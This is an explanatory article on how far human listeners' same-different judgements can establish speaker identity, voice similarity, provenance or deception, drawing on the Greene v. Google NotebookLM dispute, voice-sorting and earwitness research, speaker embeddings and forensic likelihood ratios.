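# Human listeners as ground truth for speaker identity and voice similarity

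## What a listener's judgement can and cannot establish

Voice comparison by ear means listening to two recordings and deciding whether one person made both, or how alike the two voices sound. Researchers collect many such decisions, often as same-different judgements, in which a listener hears a pair of recordings and answers "one speaker" or "two". These decisions can then be used as ground truth, the answers treated as correct when scoring a person, a model or a claim. How suitable they are as ground truth depends on which fact they are meant to establish.

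In autumn 2024 a former colleague emailed the American radio host David Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. The colleague had heard NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts, and the male host sounded very much like Greene. Friends and relatives wrote with the same question, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026). Google says the voice belongs to a professional actor it hired and paid. Greene has sued Google, and Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026) reports that a California judge refused to dismiss the suit.

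### Four questions behind one resemblance

One paragraph of the complaint in *Greene v. Google* (2026) alleges that Google trained the product on Greene's recordings, that Google set out to imitate him, and that listeners think the voice is his. Each allegation needs a different kind of evidence, and the resemblance alone doesn't establish any of them.

Speaker identity refers to which person produced a recording. A witness to the session or a trustworthy log of who was at the microphone can settle it. The NotebookLM host's sentences had no human speaker because software generated them, which neither side disputes.

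Provenance is the documented origin of a recording or synthetic voice, including the recordings used to make it. The ground truth for provenance is in lists of training data, contracts, an actor's session files and engineers' logs. In the complaint, Greene infers that his voice was in the training data because it could not otherwise be in the podcasts. A listener who hears the resemblance can confirm that the voices sound alike, but not that his recordings were used.

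Perceived similarity is how alike two voices sound to listeners, whoever produced them. Listeners define this answer, because there is nothing further behind their hearing to check it against. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, gathered 124,876 same-different judgements from 1,290 people and took as their target, for each pair of recordings, the proportion who answered "same":

P(same) = number of "same" answers ÷ number of judgements

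They state that P(same) is not a ground truth about who produced the recordings. A value of 0.7 describes how those listeners answered that question about those clips. Another group might give 0.5, and each figure would be right about its own group.

Deception is a false belief that somebody actually formed about whose voice they were hearing. Listeners provide the essential evidence that somebody held the belief, but showing that it was false takes a record of identity or provenance. It also matters exactly what they believed. The former colleague who emailed Greene noticed a likeness and asked about it, but was not fooled. Mike Pesca, another former colleague, thought "That's David Greene" on first hearing, and assumed that Google had trained the tool on Greene and paid him. If Google's account is right, Pesca was mistaken about the voice's provenance, but nothing suggests he thought Greene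 had read the script in a studio.

### Five hard examples

Identical twins are perhaps the simplest example of the difference between judging who spoke and judging how similar two voices sound. *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019) reviews research from around 1970 which found that twins' voices confuse people in same-different tests. A listener who answers "one speaker" to a pair of twins is wrong about who spoke but is reporting quite accurately how the voices sound.

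A skilled impersonator creates a resemblance deliberately. Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible voices*, note that impressionists can sound convincingly like someone the audience knows. The impressionist has presumably studied recordings of the target, but the performance contains none of that audio. Listeners in different settings could give the performance the same similarity rating, yet only some of them might be deceived. A comedy audience knows who is on stage, while a person who hears the same performance over the phone may not know who is speaking.

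Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and hear one person as several, for example when someone whispers in one recording and shouts in another. Whispering reduces or removes the vocal fold vibration that gives a voice its pitch, so the two recordings have little in common acoustically. Lavan and colleagues describe a test in which people who had never seen a television series sorted 30 clips from it, each about three seconds long, into one pile per speaker. The clips came from two speakers, but the listeners made between four and nine piles, and their mistakes mostly split one person into several. Knowing how flexible voices are does not seem to prevent this mistake. *Speech After Gender* (2024) describes recordings in which one speaker deliberately produces very different voices, and both expert and non-expert listeners struggled to hear a single person.

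A natural soundalike speaks in their own voice and happens to resemble somebody else. The actor in Google's account would be one. People online who tried to identify the NotebookLM hosts named Greene, but also the technology podcaster Leo Laporte and the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. A voice can resemble several people even though only one person can have produced a given utterance. If recordings A and B come from one person, and B and C do, then A and C must too. But A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, without A resembling C, so a full set of "same" votes may not correspond to any possible set of speakers.

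The last example is a synthetic blend. Tang and Groh made 8,100 blends of two people's voice clones (a voice clone is synthetic speech made to reproduce a particular person's voice), mixing them in known proportions. Listeners comparing a blend with a real recording of one of the two people answered "same" 38% of the time on average, with individual blends ranging from 0% to 100%. The blends rightly carry no speaker label, since no single name would be correct. If a blend were made from several hundred voices, quite possibly nobody could recognise any of the contributors, even though recordings of all of them were used. Failing to recognise a person therefore doesn't establish whether their recordings were used, just as recognising Greene doesn't establish it if the host is a soundalike.

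Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that neither similarity nor difference is enough on its own to establish or exclude a speaker's identity. They want examiners to report a likelihood ratio instead, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the speaker is the same than if the speakers differ.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far answers repeat from one listener to the next, or from one day to another, while validity is whether they match the fact they are supposed to stand for. Suppose ten people hear a woman whisper one sentence and shout another, and nine of them answer "two speakers". Ten new listeners do the same test, and nine again answer "two". Agreement is high, but eighteen of the twenty are wrong. Recruiting a thousand more listeners would not help, because averaging cancels errors that vary between people but not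 errors they share. The same votes are, however, a valid measure of whether the whisper and the shout *sound* like one person.

Listeners can agree closely with one another and still be wrong about who is speaking. Tang and Groh split their listeners at random into two halves and correlated the halves' P(same) values across pairs. This measures reliability and sets a noise ceiling, the highest score a model can be expected to reach against such labels. For pairs of different real recordings, reliability was 0.87 when the same person had made both and 0.85 when two people had. Yet the majority contradicted the speaker label on 11% of all different-speaker pairs and 19% of all same-speaker pairs.

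Most listeners answered "different" on 19% of the 900 same-speaker pairs. In 400 of those 900 pairs, one recording is real and the other is a clone. The benchmark labels these pairs "same", but "different" is arguably right because the person never spoke the cloned words. Most listeners answered "different" on 26% of the clone pairs. Among the 500 pairs made only from real recordings, most listeners mistook one speaker for two in about 67, or roughly 13%.

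### Misses, false alarms and bias

A single accuracy figure does not show which way a listener errs. The invented table below gives one listener's answers to 100 pairs and how sure the listener was of each answer.

| Listener's answer | 50 same-speaker pairs | 50 different-speaker pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly the same | 25 | 4 |
| Probably the same | 13 | 8 |
| Probably different | 8 | 13 |
| Certainly different | 4 | 25 |

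If both "same" answers count as a verdict of "same", the listener mistakes one speaker for two in 12 of the 50 same-speaker pairs, a miss rate of 24%, and two speakers for one in 12 of the 50 different-speaker pairs, a false-alarm rate of 24%. A more cautious reading counts only "certainly the same", which raises misses to 25 (50%) and lowers false alarms to 4 (8%). A lenient reading counts everything except "certainly different", which gives 4 misses and 25 false alarms. The listener's hearing is the same under all three readings, and the rates differ because of response bias, the tendency to favour one answer regardless of the evidence.

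The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") separates the ability to tell speakers apart from that tendency:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of same-speaker pairs that the listener calls "same". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.08) is −1.41. For the cautious reading, d′ is therefore 0 − (−1.41), or 1.41. The other two readings also give a d′ of about 1.41, though accuracy is 76% on the middle reading and 71% on the others. A d′ of 0 means the listener is guessing. Bias is measured separately by c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is +0.70 for the cautious reading, 0 for the middle one and −0.70 for the lenient one. These numbers are invented, and in real data d′ often shifts somewhat with the cutoff.

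The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the cutoff where misses and false alarms are equally frequent, here 24%. Finding it requires graded answers or scores, because a yes-or-no answer gives error rates at only one cutoff. The EER is useful for comparing people and machines on one scale. *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines* (2020), for instance, reports an EER of 6.96% for native listeners on read speech, compared with 14.35% for an automatic system.

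However, an EER does not show how a test will perform in use. If the listener in the table judged 1,000 pairs, only 10 of them same-speaker pairs, the middle cutoff would yield about 8 correct "same" verdicts and about 238 false ones. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. With a classifier for detecting unauthorized voices, a miss lets such a voice through, while a false alarm blocks a legitimate one.

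### Speaker embeddings

Automatic systems judge a pair of recordings by comparing speaker embeddings. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a voice, commonly a few hundred of them, whatever the length of the recording. Developers of speaker-recognition models train them to distinguish speakers, so recordings of one person tend to get similar lists. The usual comparison between two lists **a** and **b** is cosine similarity:

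cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The score is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. It is +1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A cutoff turns the score into a verdict, which can be a miss or a false alarm, as a listener's can.

Automatic systems also have trouble telling twins apart. In *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech*, Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues (2024) tested one system on ten pairs of identical twin brothers. Its equal error rate between twins was 20% on five-second samples and 10% on thirty-second samples, compared with 1% or less for unrelated men. On the longer samples, the most similar twins had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, while one man's samples averaged only 0.75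 when compared with each other.

An embedding is also a biased measure of how a voice sounds. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that widely used embeddings capture pitch range and timbre but largely miss rhythm, and that noise, equalization and clip length all shift the scores. A model that is better at telling speakers apart does not necessarily predict listeners' judgements better. One model that Tang and Groh tested had an EER of 12% against speaker labels, but it predicted listeners' answers as well as models with EERs below 2%.

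### The argument for using listeners as ground truth

Listeners have an obvious practical attraction. The production records may be missing, or in the hands of the company under suspicion, and a panel of listeners is easy to recruit. Written out, the argument for treating their majority answer as the correct one seems to need something like these premises:

1. People can hear who is speaking, at least well enough to beat chance comfortably on the kind of recording at issue.
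2. Listeners agree, so a second panel would give much the same answers as the first.
3. The errors that remain vary from listener to listener, so pooling the answers removes them.
4. No other available source, such as a phonetician or an automatic system, does better.
5. All of this carries over from natural voices to synthetic ones.
6. The panel resembles the people whose reactions matter, and hears the voices in similar conditions.
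7. The fact in dispute is one that hearing can reach.

How many of these premises are necessary depends on the question. For perceived similarity, agreement and a suitable panel are mostly enough, since there is no further fact for listeners to get wrong. Speaker identity requires more of the premises. The premise that errors vary between listeners already looks doubtful for whispered, shouted or otherwise changeable voices, where people tend to make the same mistake.

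Whether a panel's judgements can show that a voice deceived its audience probably depends mostly on how closely the panel resembles that audience. A recruit who has been told to compare two clips listens for differences, while somebody half-following a podcast does not, so the recruit's answer of "different" is weak evidence that the podcast listener noticed anything. Nor does an answer of "same" show that the podcast listener had a particular person in mind.

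However well listeners hear, they cannot establish from resemblance whose recordings were used to build a synthetic voice. A soundalike leads them to suspect that another person's recordings were used when they were not, and a blend of many voices hides the recordings that went into it. A strong resemblance is still a fair reason to ask a developer for its training records.

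## How accurately people match voices

Treating listeners' answers as ground truth for speaker identity assumes that people can hear who is speaking. How well they do depends heavily on the task, and discussions of voice recognition tend to mix up three tasks. In unfamiliar matching, a listener compares recordings of strangers and decides which ones share a speaker. A recruited panel comparing two clips is usually doing this. In familiar recognition, a listener has to recognize a voice they already know. The former colleagues who thought of David Greene when they heard NotebookLM were doing this. In recognition from memory, a listener who heard a stranger once, such as a witness who overheard a burglar, later tries to pick that voice out from others.

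People's results on one voice task are a poor guide to their results on another. Stevenage, Symons and colleagues (2019), in *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, cite earlier work that found no association between people's scores at recognising familiar voices and their scores at telling unfamiliar ones apart. Some patients with brain lesions have lost one of these abilities and kept the other. However, Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues (2021), in *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, point out that the patient studies varied both the task and the familiarity of the voices, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference.

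### Variation within one voice

Some of the variation in a voice is deliberate. People raise their pitch and lengthen their vowels to talk over noise, exaggerate their vowels for babies, and sound different reading aloud than in conversation. Other changes are involuntary. Excitement raises pitch within seconds, a cold or a night without sleep alters the voice for a while, and ageing typically lowers women's pitch and raises men's. A 2018 review by Lavan and colleagues collects these effects and describes a study in which Kreiman and colleagues recorded people over several sessions, speaking neutrally, emotionally and to pets. The variation within a speaker was large but did not exceed the variation between speakers. These were laboratory recordings, and a person's voice could well vary more in daily life.

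This variation makes it harder to recognise that two clips come from one speaker than that they come from two. To answer "one speaker", a listener has to accept that the differences could all come from a single person, which takes some idea of how much that person's voice can vary, whereas hearing a difference that seems too big is enough to answer "two speakers". Researchers call the first skill "telling people together" and the second "telling people apart". Listeners who have never met the speaker can only go by how voices vary in general, so they easily mistake an unusual change in the speaker's voice for a change of speaker. The 2018 review describes an experiment by Reich and Duke in which speakers disguised themselves by sounding hoarse, nasal or extremely slow, and listeners did significantly worse when a pair included a disguised sentence. In another experiment, listeners matched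 speakers across different kinds of sound, such as a spontaneous laugh and a series of vowels, and in some conditions they did no better than chance.

### Voice-sorting experiments

In a voice-sorting task like the television experiment described earlier, listeners can play the clips as often as they like, and nobody tells them how many speakers there are. Several later experiments have followed up on that one.

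In a 2021 paper, Lavan and colleagues tested listeners on clips of two male characters from *Breaking Bad*, an American crime drama. The listeners, 27 who had never watched the show and 29 who had, each sorted two sets of 30 clips by speaker. One set was calm and conversational, and the other included shouting and growling. The median non-viewer heard nine speakers in each set, with individual counts from 4 to 15 for the calm clips and 3 to 16 for the expressive ones. The median viewer heard three speakers in the calm set and two in the expressive set, though a few heard as many as nine.

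Listeners who don't know a speaker also mistake one voice for several when the recordings vary much less than this. Stevenage, Symons and colleagues recorded three women lecturers reading the children's story *Mr Tickle* in the same quiet room, and cut the readings into 52 clips of roughly one to six seconds for listeners to sort by speaker. Twenty listeners knew the lecturers as teachers or colleagues. They all thought there were three or four speakers, and 11 of them sorted every clip correctly. The 23 listeners who did not know the lecturers thought there were 6.87 speakers on average (range 2 to 18), and none sorted every clip correctly.

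In the same results, strangers put a pair of clips from one lecturer in the same pile 47% of the time, compared with 93% for people who knew her. They put clips of different lecturers together 9% of the time, compared with 1% for people who knew the lecturers. The researchers had expected familiarity to make little difference to this error, because strangers in earlier sorting studies had rarely made it. Most of the confusion was between two lecturers, whose clips strangers put together 17% of the time. The rate was 5% when either of them was paired with the third, whose vocal resonances were measurably different. How often people mistake two speakers for one therefore depends a good deal on which speakers the researchers choose.

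Sorting may somewhat exaggerate how often listeners split one speaker into several. A listener who is unsure about a clip can start another pile, and one early decision to keep two groups of clips apart separates many same-speaker pairs.

### Same-different judgements on natural recordings

The other experiment in the 2021 paper avoided that problem by having listeners judge pairs one at a time. It used the same *Breaking Bad* clips, which last between 1.2 and 4 seconds. The listeners were 62 people who had never seen the series and 59 who had watched at least one season. About half of each group heard the calm, "low-expressive" set, and the rest heard the "high-expressive" one. The 30 clips in a set make 435 possible pairs, and each listener judged 145 of them. In about half of those, both clips came from the same speaker. Listeners could not replay the clips and received no feedback.

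The percentages below are the published group averages. The values of d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) are calculated from them using the formulas given earlier.

| Clips and listeners | All pairs correct | Same-speaker pairs correct | Different-speaker pairs correct | Approximate d′ | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-expressive, unfamiliar | 68.8% | 57.0% | 80.6% | 1.04 | +0.34 |
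| Low-expressive, familiar | 81.2% | 72.5% | 89.9% | 1.87 | +0.34 |
| High-expressive, unfamiliar | 59.6% | 52.4% | 66.3% | 0.48 | +0.18 |
| High-expressive, familiar | 71.6% | 69.4% | 73.6% | 1.14 | +0.06 |

For the first row, the hit rate is 0.570 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.806, or 0.194. Their positions on the normal curve are 0.18 and −0.86, so d′ is 0.18 + 0.86 = 1.04, and c is −½(0.18 − 0.86) = +0.34. A positive c means listeners lean towards answering "different".

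Listeners who had not watched the series mistook one man for two in 43% of the calm same-speaker pairs. Watching the series raised d′ by 0.83 for the calm clips and 0.66 for the expressive ones. With the calm clips, viewers leaned towards "different" as much as non-viewers did, so their advantage there seems to come from hearing the difference between the two men better rather than from being readier to answer "same". With the expressive clips, non-viewers' sensitivity roughly halved, and they made many errors in both directions, mistaking two men for one in about a third of the different-speaker pairs. Viewers scored somewhat better on those pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

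The lean also makes strangers' "same" answers about calm clips more reliable than their "different" answers. If half of all pairs share a speaker, "same" is right about 75% of the time (57.0 out of 57.0 + 19.4) and "different" about 65% of the time (80.6 out of 80.6 + 43.0).

The d′ and c values are rough. Because the function z is curved, a d′ calculated from the group's average rates isn't the same as the average of the listeners' own d′ values, and it is usually too low when listeners differ a lot. The listeners here differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points on the calm same-speaker pairs. The formula also treats each pair as a yes-or-no question, and other models of how people compare two sounds would give larger values. Perhaps the most serious limit is that the clips came from only two actors, so every figure for different-speaker pairs describes how easily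 listeners can tell those two men apart.

Both groups of listeners based their answers partly on how acoustically similar the clips were, so people's judgments of identity seem to be partly judgments of similarity. For each increase of one standard deviation in the similarity of the two clips' frequency spectra, the odds of a "same" answer were multiplied by 1.72 for calm clips and 1.28 for expressive ones, with no detectable difference between viewers and non-viewers.

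### Impersonators and singers

Stevenage, Singh and Dixey (2023), in *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, take a much more favourable view of listeners, calling their ability "rather exceptional". They looked for tasks hard enough to make performance collapse, but it never quite did.

In their first experiment, 54 students heard clips of 12 celebrities they knew, of professional impersonators of those celebrities, and of other celebrities matched for sex, rough age and accent. In three separate tasks, the students judged whether two clips shared a speaker, whether a single clip was really the celebrity named with it, and which of two clips was the named celebrity. The students made significantly more mistakes with the impersonators than with the matched celebrities, but they did better than chance in all three tasks.

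Students still mistook some impersonators for the celebrity more than half the time. This happened with 2 of the 12 impersonators when students compared two clips, and with 4 of the 12 when they had one clip and a name. One of the impersonators was chosen over the real celebrity more than half the time even when students could compare the two.

In the second experiment, 40 other students tried to pair each of 12 singing clips with a speaking clip of the same person, chosen from 15. They did this once with famous British singers and once with unknown ones, and did better with the famous singers. With unknown singers they still beat chance, but not by much (p = 0.020), and one singer was never paired correctly. The paper cites an earlier study by Peynircioğlu, Rabinovitz and Repice, which used a same-different test where guessing would give about 50%. Listeners in that study matched spoken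 to sung words by unfamiliar people 61.5% of the time, and spoken to sung vowels 54.5% of the time.

These results conflict with the *Breaking Bad* ones less than the word "exceptional" suggests. The students knew the impersonators' targets, so that experiment was closer to familiar recognition than to unfamiliar matching. They could also replay the clips, which lasted 3 to 8 seconds, or about 8 seconds for speech in the singing test. The impersonations may have been easier to detect than they seem, because impersonators often exaggerate. On a combined acoustic measure, the impersonations were closer to the target than the matched celebrity was in only 5 of the 12 cases. Finally, the paper's standard of success was doing better than chance. That standard is sensible for testing whether an ability exists, but answers used as ground truth have to be right far more often. Listeners unfamiliar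 with *Breaking Bad* also did better than chance, but still got about 40% of the expressive pairs wrong.

One result suggests that familiarity can also reduce accuracy. When students simply had to pair two speaking clips, they mistook more celebrities for one another than they did unknown speakers. The researchers suspect that knowing how much a voice can vary makes listeners too willing to accept different-sounding clips as the same person. They did not predict this result, and the lecturers' colleagues and students did not show the effect, so it needs replicating. The unknown speakers' clips probably also varied less, which would have made them easier to pair.

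The same paper describes an older experiment by López and colleagues in which listeners judged similarity and identity differently. Five impersonators imitated three target speakers, once from memory and once straight after hearing a recording. Listeners rated the imitations that followed a recording as more similar to the target, but they were more inclined to accept the imitations from memory, which were closer to caricature, as the target's own voice.

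### Memory for a voice heard once

Research on earwitnesses, people who heard a culprit but didn't see them, began with the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby son. Lindbergh testified that Bruno Hauptmann's voice was the one he had heard call out a few words when the ransom was handed over. According to the British Psychological Society, he had heard it three years before he testified. *Speaker Identification in Court*, a law review article, notes that Lindbergh apparently gave the grand jury a shorter version of the words than others have quoted.

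The case prompted the psychologist Frances McGehee to test how long people remember a stranger's voice. Her students heard someone read a passage and later tried to pick that reader out of five. *Long-term memory for unfamiliar voices* (Papcun, Kreiman and Davis, 1989) gives her results as 83% correct after a day, 80.8% after a week, 68.5% after two weeks, 57% after a month and 13% after five months. The last figure is below the 20% that guessing would produce. The paper also cautions that McGehee used groups of different sizes without saying which group had which delay, and that she ran no significance tests. In two sessions, which she doesn't identify, most of the class called out when the right voice came on.

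In a stricter test by Papcun and colleagues, 90 listeners who knew they would be tested later each heard one young Californian man conduct a telephone survey for about a minute and a half. One, two or four weeks later, they heard ten men, including the original one, and judged each voice separately. The researchers told them that the man might appear once, several times or never.

| Delay | Correct identifications (of 30) | False identifications (of 270) | Share of "heard before" answers that were right |
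|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 20 | 16 | 56% |
| Two weeks | 21 | 27 | 44% |
| Four weeks | 17 | 25 | 40% |

The earlier formula gives a d′ of about 2.0 after one week and about 1.5 after four. Most listeners could still recognise the man's voice by then, but most of the voices they identified as his belonged to other people.

Shorter delays, of up to a day, seem to matter little. *Learning unfamiliar voices* (Legge, 1984) mentions an earlier study that found no significant loss between an immediate test and one 24 hours later. *Time to reflect on voice parades* (Pautz, McDougall and colleagues, 2023) likewise found no meaningful difference between delays of five minutes and 24 hours, and found that having listeners reflect on the voice after hearing it didn't help.

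### Voice line-ups

In England and Wales, police can ask an earwitness to attend a voice parade, a line-up of recordings. Government guidelines recommend nine voices, the suspect's and eight others ("foils"), with about a minute of speech from each. *Identifying unfamiliar voices* (Pautz, McDougall and colleagues, 2023) tested this procedure on 271 people, who heard a one-minute telephone call without knowing that a memory test would follow. After five minutes of word puzzles, they heard nine voices, which the researchers had chosen to sound alike, as in a real case. The researchers told them that the speaker might not be among the nine.

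When the speaker was present, 38% of listeners picked the right voice, 55% picked a foil and 7% picked nobody. When the speaker was absent, 85% picked somebody. *Voice parade procedures*, an earlier study with 92 participants, had similar results, with 39% correct when the speaker was present and only 6% correctly picking nobody when the speaker was absent. These hit rates are much lower than those in Papcun and colleagues' study, even though the delay was minutes instead of weeks. Likely reasons are that the foils were more alike and that the listeners had no warning of a test.

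If an innocent suspect sounds no more like the culprit than the eight foils do, a witness will pick the suspect about 9.5% of the time, which is one ninth of 85%. A witness picks a guilty suspect 38% of the time. A witness is therefore about four times as likely to pick the suspect if the suspect is guilty, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. The ratio is lower if an innocent suspect sounds more like the culprit than the foils do.

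### Confidence and suggestion

*Voice parade procedures* reviews studies with mock jurors, which suggest that a witness's confidence influences jurors and that jurors tend to find voice identification convincing. The paper's own participants were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. In the 271-person experiment, confidence was related to accuracy for listeners who heard 60-second samples in the parade, but there was no meaningful link for those who heard 15 or 30 seconds.

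The link between confidence and accuracy may be weak rather than absent. Papcun and colleagues found that more certain answers were more often correct, and the statistic that most earlier studies used can also understate the relationship. People also seem to have some sense of when a task is too hard for them. Among listeners who sorted the *Mr Tickle* clips, those who didn't know the lecturers rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.7 for those who did.

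Asking a witness to choose a voice may itself prompt them to pick someone. A witness who compares the nine voices with each other and picks the one closest to the voice they remember will nearly always find a candidate. To reduce this effect, *Voice parade procedures* ran a second experiment that required a decision after each voice instead of one at the end. Overall accuracy was higher with separate decisions.

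A name may work in a similar way. The impersonators fooled people most often when listeners heard a single clip and were asked whether it was a particular celebrity. The impersonators also talked about the kinds of things their targets talk about, which Stevenage, Singh and Dixey think may have made listeners more willing to accept them. It's unclear how much the name contributed, because listeners in that task also had no second clip to compare. Still, if someone agrees that a voice is David Greene's after being told it is, that's probably weaker evidence of recognition than if they had thought of him unprompted. McGehee's students had an even stronger prompt, since they could hear their classmates' verdicts before giving their own.

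### Clip length

Longer recordings help in some tasks but not all. *A meta-analysis on study and sample characteristics modulating mock earwitness performance* (Leue and Wichert, 2024) covered 66 experiments on simulated earwitnesses and found that they performed better with longer recordings when the target was in the line-up. Longer clips also help people identify famous voices, according to the review *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*. Length may matter for matching unfamiliar voices too. In the *Mr Tickle* experiment, one of the clips that listeners sorted worst lasted about one second, compared with an average of 2.4 seconds.

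The length of each voice sample in a line-up seems to matter less. In the nine-voice line-ups, 15-second samples gave 45% correct identifications and 60-second samples gave 37%, which is not a meaningful difference with about 45 listeners per group. Longer samples give listeners more information, but listeners also hear more speech between the first voice and their decision.

### Language and accent

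People are usually better at recognising speakers of their own language. Choi, Xiong and colleagues found this again in *Reverse Hierarchical Processing of Speech in Talker Identification*. Listeners relied more on basic acoustic features in an unfamiliar language, and their pupils dilated more, a common sign of effort. In their own language, they could also draw on how a person pronounces particular sounds and words. Matching a bilingual speaker's voice across two languages is harder than matching it within one.

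The evidence on regional accents is similar but less consistent. *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception* (Njie, Lavan and McGettigan, 2022) reviews several line-up studies in which listeners did better with their own accent, including one on English and Scottish voices. It also cites a study of American and Australian voices that found no such advantage. In the paper's own experiment, 126 people sorted clips of two characters from *Derry Girls*, a comedy set in Northern Ireland. Some listeners came from Northern Ireland and some from the south-east or east of England, and about half of each group had watched the series. Knowing the accent helped, but knowing the characters gave a larger and more consistent advantage.

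Accent can also bias listeners' answers. *Hearing people speak in different accents biases voice discrimination* (Santos, Kapadia and Feinberg, 2025) used voice cloning to give the same voice a British, Polish or Mandarin accent, and asked 1,000 people whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. A shared accent made listeners about 10% more likely to answer "same". In the paper's statistical model, the coefficient for speaker, 1.81, roughly corresponds to sensitivity (d′), and the coefficient for accent, 0.41, to a bias towards "same" that was about equally large whether or not the voices matched. The first figure probably overstates sensitivity, because some pairs were a recording compared with itself. The bias makes listeners more likely to mistake two strangers with the same accent for one person, and to hear one person who changes accent as two people.

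### Differences between listeners

Listeners vary widely. In the same sorting task, one listener who didn't know the *Mr Tickle* lecturers could hear 2 speakers and another could hear 18. Leue and Wichert found that women did better than men as simulated earwitnesses, but warn that many of the underlying studies had too few participants. In the studies that *Voice parade procedures* reviews, children aged 11 to 13 seem to do at least as well as adults. Santos and colleagues note that people with dyslexia tend to be less accurate at identifying voices, which fits with the advantage listeners have when they know the language.

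Some of the variation comes from experience. *Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions* cites an experiment in which five to ten minutes of training on a voice improved recognition, but notes that training has not helped in every study. Witnesses can't go back and train, but Schaefer (2024) discusses a screening test that courts could use to assess how well a particular witness recognises voices.

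## Listeners, phoneticians and automatic systems in forensic tests

Forensic voice comparison examines recordings as evidence of who was speaking. It usually compares a questioned recording, such as an intercepted phone call whose speaker is in dispute, with a known recording, often a police interview with the suspect. Because a wrong answer can help convict someone, forensic researchers have taken care to test untrained listeners, phoneticians (specialists in the sounds of speech) and automatic systems on difficult recordings. Part of the argument for trusting a panel of listeners is that no other available source does better, and these results bear directly on that premise.

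### Likelihood ratios

Two recordings cannot show by themselves how probable it is that the suspect made the call. That also depends on the rest of the case, including how many other people could have made it. What an examiner can report is the likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(evidence if one person spoke) ÷ P(evidence if two people spoke)

The evidence is whatever the examiner has heard or measured. The top of the fraction reflects how similar the recordings are, and the bottom reflects how often that degree of similarity would occur by chance in the relevant population, such as adult men who speak Australian English. Two men with average pitch and a common accent may sound very alike and still give an LR not far above 1, because many other men would match just as well. If both recordings contain the same rare lisp, the LR is higher. Someone who judges only how alike two voices sound leaves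 out the bottom of the fraction.

A court combines the LR with the odds from everything else it knows:

odds after the voice evidence = odds before it × LR

If 1,000 other men were as likely as the suspect to have made the call, the odds against him would be 1,000 to 1. A likelihood ratio (LR) of 100 would reduce those odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 9% that he is the caller. It is easy to mistake an LR of 100 for 99% certainty.

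Yang and colleagues say an examiner should first check that the recordings contain enough comparable speech. They accept a verbal scale for the strength of the evidence when the data cannot support a number, as long as the examiner explains the reasoning and the uncertainty.

### Scoring likelihood ratios with Cllr

An error rate treats an LR of 2 and an LR of 2,000 as the same answer, although they would have very different effects on a jury. Forensic researchers therefore prefer the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

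Cllr = ½ × [ (1/Nₛ) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRₛ) + (1/N_d) Σ log₂(1 + LR_d) ]

Nₛ is the number of same-speaker pairs in the test, and LRₛ is the likelihood ratio given for each of them. N_d and LR_d are the corresponding values for different-speaker pairs. Each ratio receives a penalty, which is small if the ratio strongly supports the correct conclusion and large if it strongly supports the wrong one. Cllr is the average penalty, with equal weight for the two kinds of pair, so lower values are better.

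Take one same-speaker pair and one different-speaker pair, and three listeners who each give the same answer to both.

| Answer to both pairs | Penalty, same-speaker pair | Penalty, different-speaker pair | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR = 2 ("slightly favours same") | log₂(1.5) = 0.58 | log₂(3) = 1.58 | 1.08 |
| LR = 100 ("strongly favours same") | log₂(1.01) = 0.01 | log₂(101) = 6.66 | 3.34 |
| LR = 1 ("no idea") | log₂(2) = 1 | log₂(2) = 1 | 1 |

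The cautious and the confident listener each judge one pair correctly and one incorrectly. The confident listener's penalty is 0.57 lower than the cautious listener's for the correct answer and 5.07 higher for the wrong one.

An LR of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and its penalty is always 1, whoever was speaking. A Cllr of 1 therefore means that the answers carried no useful information, and a value above 1 means that a court would have done better to ignore them. A listener who scores above 1 may still be able to hear the difference between speakers. From the formula, somebody who always answers 100 to 1, in either direction, has to be right about 85% of the time to score below 1, while somebody who always answers 2 to 1 has to be right only about 59% of the time.

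### The courtroom study

Common-law courts allow an expert to testify only if the testimony helps the judge or jury do something they could not do as well alone, and they have tended to assume that anybody can compare voices. The High Court of Australia has called recognising a speaker by voice "a commonplace of human experience". An American court decided in 2013 that a jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to do it. In a Canadian appeal, the forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison presented results from an automatic system, and the opposing lawyer asked why the judge could not simply listen and decide.

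*Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, a three-part study by Morrison and his co-authors, tries to answer that question (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022; Basu, Weber and colleagues, 2023; Bali, Basu and colleagues, 2024). They based their recordings on a real case. The questioned clips imitated a landline call with other people talking in the background, and the known clips imitated an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. All the speakers were Australian men. In Part I, listeners judged 31 same-speaker and 30 different-speaker pairs of clips, each about 15 seconds long, and could replay them as often as they liked. The two clips in a same-speaker pair came from different recording sessions.

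Listeners estimated how many times more likely the properties of the voices would be if one man had spoken than if two had, or the reverse. The researchers admit that many listeners may just have entered a number for how sure they felt.

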